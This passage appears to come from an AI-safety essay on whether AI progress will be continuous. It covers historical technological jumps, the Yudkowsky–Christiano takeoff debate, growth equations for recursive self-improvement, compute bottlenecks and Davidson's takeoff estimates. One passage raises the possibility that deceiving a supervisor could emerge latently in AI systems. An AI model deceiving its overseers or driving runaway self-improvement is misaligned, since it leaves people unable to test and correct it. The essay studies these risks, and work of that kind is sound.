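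The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. A ship five times heavier needs something like five times the material, so its size was unsurprising given what went into it. The Paris Gun may be a similar case, since Grace suggests that a gun that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air might have been feasible for some time before Germany wanted one to frighten Parisians.

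Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a 2,250-fold gain:

$$\log_2(2250) \approx 11.1 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 11.1 \times 500 \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts' own extrapolation gives about 7,000. Inputs rose too. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

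The spending explains only part of the leap. No budget would have made chemical explosives 2,000 times stronger, because chemical bonds don't store that much energy. A forecaster who knew the budget and extrapolated from dynamite would still have been far off, so energy per unit of weight jumped relative to inputs as well as time. However, AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on that measure is weak.

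The transatlantic records jumped because of a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years after 1903, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone plotting the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the record. Grace makes the same point about missiles, which must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Jumps like these are a reason to track the variable that limits a technology, even if nobody yet cares about it for its own sake.

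### AlphaGo and learning effort

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the AI case that people argue about most. Yudkowsky counts it as a discontinuity. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replies that too few people had cared about computer Go for progress to be gradual, and that he would expect far fewer such surprises if trillions of dollars went into AI. By that reasoning, progress should be smoother now that developers spend heavily on AI.

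Kulveit noted in *Continuity Assumptions* that the jump shrinks if progress is plotted against learning effort instead of time. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned Go in hours, which looks like a vertical line on a graph measured in calendar time. But it played millions of games against itself in those hours, so a graph of skill against games played shows a long climb. A person who played ten games a day would need about 270 years to play one million.

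Kulveit gave no data, but the point is convincing for learning within a single system. It doesn't settle the comparison between systems. The strongest earlier Go programs relied on tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game, and had no comparable way to improve by practice. The essayist Gwern, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten account, says that progress in such programs had stagnated and that pure tree search still did not approach human champions in 2021.

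Another commenter in the discussion of Sempere's estimate attributed AlphaGo to a jump in resources. That is probably half of the explanation, as it was for nuclear weapons. DeepMind spent more than its predecessors, but it also had a method that could turn the extra spending into skill. A forecast based on the old method and the new budget would have underestimated AlphaGo.

### Yudkowsky's five sources of discontinuity

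The fullest list of reasons to expect jumps long predates today's language models. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) described three sources of discontinuity, and he soon added recursion and "magic", his term for unknown unknowns.

In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to the next. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that let some people specialize. Yudkowsky argues that a cascade can speed up progress while the effort behind it stays constant. This threatens approximate continuity, because capability would then rise faster relative to inputs and not only over time. Christiano would reply that each improvement is still a separate step, with a slightly worse system before it. That helps a developer who tests between steps, but it doesn't help anyone forecast the steps, and Yudkowsky himself thinks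 that predicting what will cascade is very difficult.

#### The chain reaction

A cycle feeds its output back into its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Whether the radiation kept growing depended on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. With $k$ below 1, the radiation rose and levelled off. In the final experiment $k$ reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. In an almost identical reactor with $k$ at 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off.

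The change was less sudden than this makes it sound. Below the threshold, each neutron from a steady outside source leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. The total is 100 at $k = 0.99$, 1,000 at 0.999 and nearly 1,700 at 0.9994. The level at which the radiation settled therefore climbed ever more steeply as the pile approached the threshold, and Fermi's team watched it do so. Fermi had also calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had a powerful model of the process. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

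The Astral Codex Ten account questions the chain-reaction analogy. Neutrons escape from a nuclear pile, but an AI system doesn't lose its improvements, so any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold, however slowly it does so. People and AI systems also share the work, and the human hours needed for each advance could fall gradually towards zero. Under DeepMind's definition, the growth is in an input, automated research effort. The chain reaction is therefore a serious argument that progress could become very fast, but a weaker argument against approximate continuity.

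#### Insight and the rest of the list

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. AI Impacts replies that people have found many simple and valuable ideas before, but that jumps have been rare. That record makes a future jump less likely but doesn't rule one out. If one researcher's ordinary month of work advanced capability as much as everyone's work over the previous ten years, capability would have jumped relative to inputs.

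Superconductors show what a jump from a research breakthrough can look like. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at roughly that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin a year later. A surge in spending doesn't obviously explain this. AI Impacts reports that the record afterwards rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace found the same pattern in other fields. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at one of the changes. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a laboratory that has just had one surprise should expect faster progress to follow, rather than the old trend continuing from a higher starting point.

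Recursion means that AI systems improve the methods that make AI systems better. Yudkowsky's own example is Eurisko, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules, but still ran out of useful changes. Whether a stronger system would also run out depends on the returns to research, which depend on how fast inputs can grow.

The hardest item to answer is "magic", the possibility that a mind smarter than ours might find leaps that we can't imagine. Victorians imagining the future, for example, would have thought of giant engines but not of nanotechnology. No evidence could refute this possibility. It justifies wider error bars on any forecast, but in both directions, because unknown obstacles could also slow progress.

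### The step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's other main example comes from evolution. According to the account of his dispute with Christiano, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with fairly unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to invent mathematics and spaceships. Most scale-ups of AI might likewise bring ordinary gains until one brings radically different abilities. The human line evolved over about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals spread, or 1.4% of that time. The same share of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year.

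Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability, so chimpanzees could have been a few simple changes away from being much better at technology without evolution making those changes. AI developers do aim for useful skills, so they would not pass up an easy tenfold gain. The Astral Codex Ten account compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, then appears to improve overnight when it does.

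Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. In his view, this proves that small changes can produce abilities in many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming for. In a later discussion, a reader similarly used Christiano's own reply against him, arguing that if simple changes would have transformed chimpanzees, they might transform neural networks too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticises Christiano's reply, but its arguments moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

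AI Impacts raises another doubt, that human success may owe less to individual brains than to language, which lets groups share innovations. If so, much of the leap came from accumulated knowledge, which is itself an input. Language models already train on much of that knowledge, so they may have made this jump from the start.

Christiano's answer seems strong for skills that customers pay for, because developers measure and invest in those at every stage. It is weaker for skills that nobody is trying to sell, such as deceiving a supervisor, and these are the skills a safety plan has to address. Developers have no commercial reason to improve such a skill step by step, so it could stay latent and then appear as a by-product of something else, as mathematics did in humans.

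### A new paradigm

A method usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. According to Astral Codex Ten, Gwern describes progress as a stack of these S-curves. A long smooth trend then depends on somebody finding a new method before the old one flattens out, which isn't guaranteed. The trend can stall if the next method comes late, or jump if that method is much better from the start or if nobody was watching it while it was still weak.

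Large stocks of compute make such a jump easier. Suppose researchers demonstrate a new method with $10^{22}$ FLOP, while their laboratory already trains its ordinary models with $10^{27}$. The laboratory could give the new method 100,000 times as much compute in its next run without increasing its total compute, so an outsider would see capability jump while inputs held steady. The jump would still fit the assumption if inputs were counted as only the compute behind the new method, because that would have risen enormously. The laboratory could also avoid most of the surprise by scaling the method up tenfold at a time and testing at each stage, if competition left it enough time.

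A new method will probably first become useful while it is still inefficient, at a scale that only the largest laboratories can afford, and researchers will then make it cheaper. If so, expensive and mediocre versions should come before powerful ones, which would provide some warning. This is Christiano's argument again, and it holds only if a mediocre version does something that people notice.

Shah and colleagues would rethink their whole plan after a large change of paradigm, but it is difficult to recognise when one has happened. Their description of the present paradigm is broad enough to include the move from predicting text to reinforcement learning, and might include many methods not yet invented. After a jump, a defender of the assumption could always say that the paradigm had changed. To be useful, the condition would have to specify the signs of a new paradigm in advance, such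 as a method whose small-scale results improve clearly faster with compute than the current method's. A laboratory could then start rethinking its plan before it trained the large model.

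## How smooth progress in inputs can become very fast in calendar time

If AI systems did AI research, a laboratory could increase its research effort by running more copies of them, rather than only by hiring people. Every discovery that reduced the computing power each copy needed would free chips for more copies, which could make further discoveries. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", a term people now use for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. This is less certain than Good thought, because discoveries also get harder to make. Progress speeds up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of its work.

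### A growth equation for software

Shah and colleagues describe this race with an equation from the economics of innovation, based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $I$ is the research effort at a given moment, and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves, and $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.

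Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $I = cA$ for some constant $c$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

The growth rate now rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Economists call the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if $r$ equals 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. The equation describes recursion, one of the possible causes of jumps on Yudkowsky's list.

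An example with $\lambda = 1$ shows how smooth returns to effort can produce either result. Let $E$ be the total research effort since the start, when $A = 1$. The solution is

$$A = (1 + \beta\theta E)^{r}.$$

Efficiency is a smooth power of total effort, whatever the value of $r$. With $\beta = 2/3$, so that $r = 1.5$, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{2/3}$, or 1.59, times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes only 0.79 times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1.25$, so that $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort and 1.19 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes a year, and effort is in multiples of what that doubling needed.

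| Doubling of efficiency | Effort, $r = 1.5$ | Months, $r = 1.5$ | Effort, $r = 0.8$ | Months, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 1.6 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| Third | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.3 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 24.0 |

With $r = 1.5$, the first thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 52 months and the second takes about five. Yet this is the surging world described earlier, where efficiency follows the same gentle curve throughout when plotted against total research effort, including the work of AI systems. By the tenth doubling of efficiency, a laboratory that tested its models at every doubling would need to run tests every six weeks.

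Capability would rise just as regularly with effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses a slope that implies about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of training compute. If better software has the same effect as more compute, each doubling of $A$ also adds about 4.5 points, whether the doubling takes a year or a week.

None of this is evidence for approximate continuity, since the equation has no term that could produce a jump.

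### Why the infinite result is not a forecast

With $r = 1.5$, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 58 months. As a function of time, efficiency is

$$A(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{58}\right)^{-3},$$

with $t$ in months. This curve is a hyperbola-like function that goes to infinity at month 58, which economists call hyperbolic growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity in finite time, as a hyperbolic curve does. He compares the hyperbolic model to the exponential model of population growth, which works well early on but fails once overcrowding sets in. A hyperbolic curve could likewise fit progress over several orders of magnitude before some limit takes over.

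In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out two such limits: some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available, and chips can run only so fast. They add that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year. The date on which the equations reach infinity therefore means very little. The first few doublings are more informative, because they require less extrapolation.

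The returns must also eventually fall below 1, as software approaches physical limits, but progress would stay fast for a while afterwards. If $r$ dropped from 1.5 to 0.8 after the fifth doubling in the table, efficiency would still be growing about three times as fast as at the start, and the pace would take more than six further doublings to fall back to its original level.

### Estimates of the returns to research

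If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, one can read $r$ off the two rates. For the growth rate of $A$ to stay constant, the rise in $I^{\lambda}$ must exactly offset the fall in $A^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

If both triple every year, $r$ is 1. The difficulty is that both growth rates are uncertain.

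Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the most detailed estimates for software in a 2024 survey of methods. Shah and colleagues report the survey's estimate for computer chess, where the data are best, as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That implies a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes values above 1, so even these data can't establish that progress would slow down. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

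Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated $r$ for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. That count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, so the estimate of $r$ will be too high or too low if their number grew at a different rate from the number of authors counted.

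Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first would take 4.5 months, which corresponds to the roughly sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

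The 17-month figure is sensitive to both assumptions. Ho and colleagues applied another method to the same data and got a gain of 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is strange, because most models of research assume that crowding makes each person less productive. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the acceleration would take about 23 months.

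Growth in compute may explain the high value of $\lambda$. Training budgets rose along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may attribute to researchers progress that came from compute. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make $r$ too high for a world in which compute stopped growing. They also say $r$ could be too low, because most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, and because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. In that case, counting researchers understates what smarter AI systems would add.

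The step $I = cA$ works best if $A$ is the efficiency of running a model, because halving the running cost doubles the number of copies. But existing estimates of $r$ for AI research use training efficiency. Cheaper training gives a laboratory a better model for the same money, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is equivalent to. On this evidence, $r$ could easily be above or below 1.

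#### The size of the first step

The calculation by Chan and colleagues starts from today's pace, but their paper also implies that full automation could begin with a large burst of effort. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

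The figure assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. But even a small fraction of that figure would multiply research effort many times over. A huge gain in capability after such a surge in inputs would be consistent with approximate continuity, but the laboratory would have no intermediate models to test. Approximate continuity is useful here only if automation arrives in stages or the laboratory chooses to increase the workforce in stages.

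### Whether experiments would hold back the loop

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the worked example, AI labour was the only input that mattered. Suppose instead that research effort depends equally on labour and experimental compute, as the square root of their product. If the number of AI researchers doubles and compute stays fixed, effort rises only 1.41-fold. With $\beta = 2/3$, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last, so each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the one before, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

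The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Extra researchers might design experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them, or they might just wait for results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits the total. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two inputs that start out equally important, unlimited labour could at most double research effort if compute stayed fixed.

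Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, so $\sigma$ can be inferred from the size of that response.

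They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. The first uses total research compute, and its estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Its estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

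The two versions differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Over the same period, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they seem to have bought more compute as it became cheaper, while in the second they seem to have kept paying for expensive experiments because they couldn't do without them.

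Both results are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but a ratio this uncertain could well have changed over a decade.

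As the second version implies, compute can block an explosion only if useful experiments have to grow along with the models. More efficient software wouldn't remove this bottleneck by itself, since it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor. Better extrapolation would help, because a laboratory that could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. Scaling laws already allow some of this, although small runs can mislead when a method's value depends on scale.

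Compute for the final training run could be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help only at large scale, which suggests that an automated laboratory might discover excellent methods but lack the chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which better software stops helping once it outgrows the available compute. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because they had large budgets, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

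### Tasks, data and time that software cannot replace

If a tenth of the work on each discovery still takes people as long as it does now, research can never go more than ten times faster, however capable the AI systems are at the rest. Full automation removes this limit, but we have little evidence about which tasks will stay difficult. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such tasks. This shows that an explosion is possible under certain conditions, but those conditions have not been measured.

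AI may also speed up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Cutting the cost of that process tenfold makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to nothing makes training twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process.

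As a small example, METR had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model, NanoGPT, more quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a task that people had already worked on heavily, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on a newer problem.

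A shortage of training data could limit the loop to certain skills. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This partly applies to AI research, because a program can measure whether a change made training faster. Biology often requires slow and expensive physical experiments.

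An acceleration might therefore mainly affect skills that are easy to check. AI systems would rapidly get better at improving software, while a broad index of capability rose more slowly. The weaker skills would limit what the systems could do in the world, which would help a safety plan, but a laboratory that watched only the broad index could miss how quickly its research was speeding up.

#### Training time and the size of each step

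Ord argues that the generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, has received too little attention. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher better. But many improvements have to wait for the next model, and training a frontier model can take three months or more.

If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity in finite time, no matter how large the gains per generation. That would require generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. For example, if the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Some parts of the loop, such as rewriting the software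 around a model, take only seconds, but Ord expects them to stop producing improvements unless the model also gets better.

He considers the following sequence plausible. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which finally flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

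A minimum generation time rules out the infinity, but it makes the steps between models larger. In the worked example with $r = 1.5$, if the laboratory replaces its AI researchers with a better generation every three months, the first replacement is 15% more efficient than the original. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, each new generation is about 2.5 times as efficient as the one before, and after a millionfold rise, about 16 times. Efficiency still follows from research effort by the same equation, but the laboratory sees only one new model every three months.

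This matters more for approximate continuity than the question of infinity does. To keep the steps modest in a fast loop, a laboratory would have to test models partway through training or use less research effort per generation than it could.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measurements, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. But a high share of automated work doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating by itself.

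Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would, with human labour and compute held fixed. They break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from efficiency} > 1.$$

They set the first link at 1, because software efficiency and research effort (including experimental compute as well as labour) have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, the slope that gives 4.5 points per doubling. The middle link then has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

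To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 found no clear productivity gain from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The true figure over that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. If labour makes up about a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

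However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI's effect on research seems to have grown during that time. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would have been about 19%, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency improves. The table varies this rate, using figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier studies, and keeps the other two values fixed.

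| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At a tenfold yearly gain, 9% would already be enough. It is therefore a reasonable best guess from the available figures that the loop was too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration, but better data could overturn this. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and think the loop is getting stronger.

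Ord points out that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement, and no measurement over a limited range, however precise, can settle that. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Its first few months might still look like the start of a hyperbolic curve. Ord also warns against using time horizons for this kind of measurement, since a time horizon can become infinite simply because a model stops making mistakes on one kind of task.

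A long acceleration would be serious for safety planning even if it eventually stopped. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, a decade of progress at the earlier pace would take one year.

Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the shares. Growth of that size could be a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly have changed OpenAI's total research effort, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have transformed it.

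## What the assumption implies for arguments about takeoff speed

The length of a takeoff depends on how much extra input separates one level of capability from another, and on how quickly that input arrives. If $G$ is the gap in orders of magnitude, and $v$ is the number of orders of magnitude that developers add each year, the crossing takes

$$T = \frac{G}{v}.$$

"Slow" and "fast" describe only $T$. Approximate continuity concerns whether someone who knew the inputs could have forecast what each new system during takeoff would be able to do. A takeoff can be slow or fast, and approximately continuous or not, which gives four combinations.

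| | Slow by the calendar | Fast by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth in inputs | Inputs grow tenfold every two years, and each tenfold rise brings roughly the expected gain | AI systems do the research, inputs grow tenfold every few weeks, and each tenfold rise still brings roughly the expected gain |
| Abrupt in inputs | One model far exceeds its forecast, then capability barely moves for a decade | One model goes from below human level to far above it after an ordinary rise in inputs |

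The assumption excludes both cases in the bottom row and permits both in the top row.

Yudkowsky has arguments for both rows. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he once asked how long a new generation of chips would take if the minds designing it ran a million times faster than ours. They would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, so a generation that used to take 18 months might take 47 seconds if thinking were the only constraint. DeepMind could accept this, since it concerns only the speed of inputs. But Yudkowsky also expects someone to discover a missing ingredient of intelligence, which would belong in the bottom row. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than one with four times the wingspan of the last failure.

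Christiano agrees that AI systems which improve AI will lead to runaway growth. But he applies his argument about slightly worse versions to these systems too, saying that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones, so the feedback loop alone is no reason to expect a discontinuity. Barnett argues along the same lines in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, and adds that the calendar time from AGI to superintelligence seems to matter less than whether a single project breaks earlier trends. That is doubtful, because three conclusions people have drawn from continuity depend on calendar time: that there will be warning, that nobody will get far ahead, and that the economy will change first.

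### Davidson's estimate

Tom Davidson estimated both $G$ and $v$ in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured from AI that could readily do 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do practically all of it. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add around $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers.

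Davidson's best guess was that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible, because the evidence from machine learning and biology is weak.

Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. He expected it to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once developers could no longer give the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

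He then used a fuller simulation, which readers can try with their own numbers in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model with more bottlenecks, no help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI speeding up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary at random | 3 |

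Three years is the middle of a wide range. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs took less than ten months, and a tenth took more than twelve years. Most of the shortest ones combined a small gap with plenty of room to increase the largest run's share of the world's chips. If that run used 1% of them and the next one used 30%, training compute would rise thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, even if no one made any new chips. Capability might leap as a result, which would be consistent with the continuity assumption because the inputs would have leapt too.

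Davidson assumed that capability improves continuously with software research, but did not test this. In his personal forecast, he kept the three-year median but gave more weight to the extremes, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than four months and a 10% chance of one longer than twenty years. He did this partly to allow for jumps that the model can't represent.

At the bottom of his range, a single order of magnitude separates AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work from AI that could do all of it. A developer whose successive models were a factor of ten apart would then cover the whole distance in one step. This would strain the assumption even without a break in the curve, because it is close to the leap that Shah and colleagues wanted to rule out.

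### What has changed since 2023

Effective compute seems to be growing faster than Davidson's simple calculation assumed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× in computation per dollar, 2.5× in spending and 3× in software efficiency, and rounds the product down to tenfold, or one order of magnitude a year. Combining the fivefold yearly growth in training compute with the sixfold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would give about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows how long different gaps would take to cross at these rates, and at ten times the report's rate, as might happen if AI systems took over the research.

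| Gap in orders of magnitude | 0.5 a year | 1 a year | 1.5 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 8 years | 4 years | 2.7 years | 5 months |
| 8 | 16 years | 8 years | 5.3 years | 10 months |

Uncertainty about the gap matters as much as uncertainty about the speed. It is also unclear whether takeoff has begun. In 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work, but warned that this share would be hard to measure. Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own research and development in August 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company's work and that work still involved human supervision.

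Davidson's median for AGI was 2043, and Kannegieter, who reviewed the report, offered five arguments for later dates. In the model, takeoff tends to be slower if AGI is harder to build, because the gap can be larger and the largest training run already uses a big share of the world's chips by the time developers start to cross it.

Davidson himself listed other weaknesses in the model, which has no term for data or training environments and ignores delays between developing a system and deploying it. Even so, a later reviewer of his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". Genewein and colleagues point to two newer models. Epoch AI's GATE links AI capability to investment and economic growth, and a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors addresses when automating AI research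 would produce explosive growth.

### From human level to superintelligence

Davidson thought going from AGI to systems that far surpass people at practically everything would probably take less than a year, because AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

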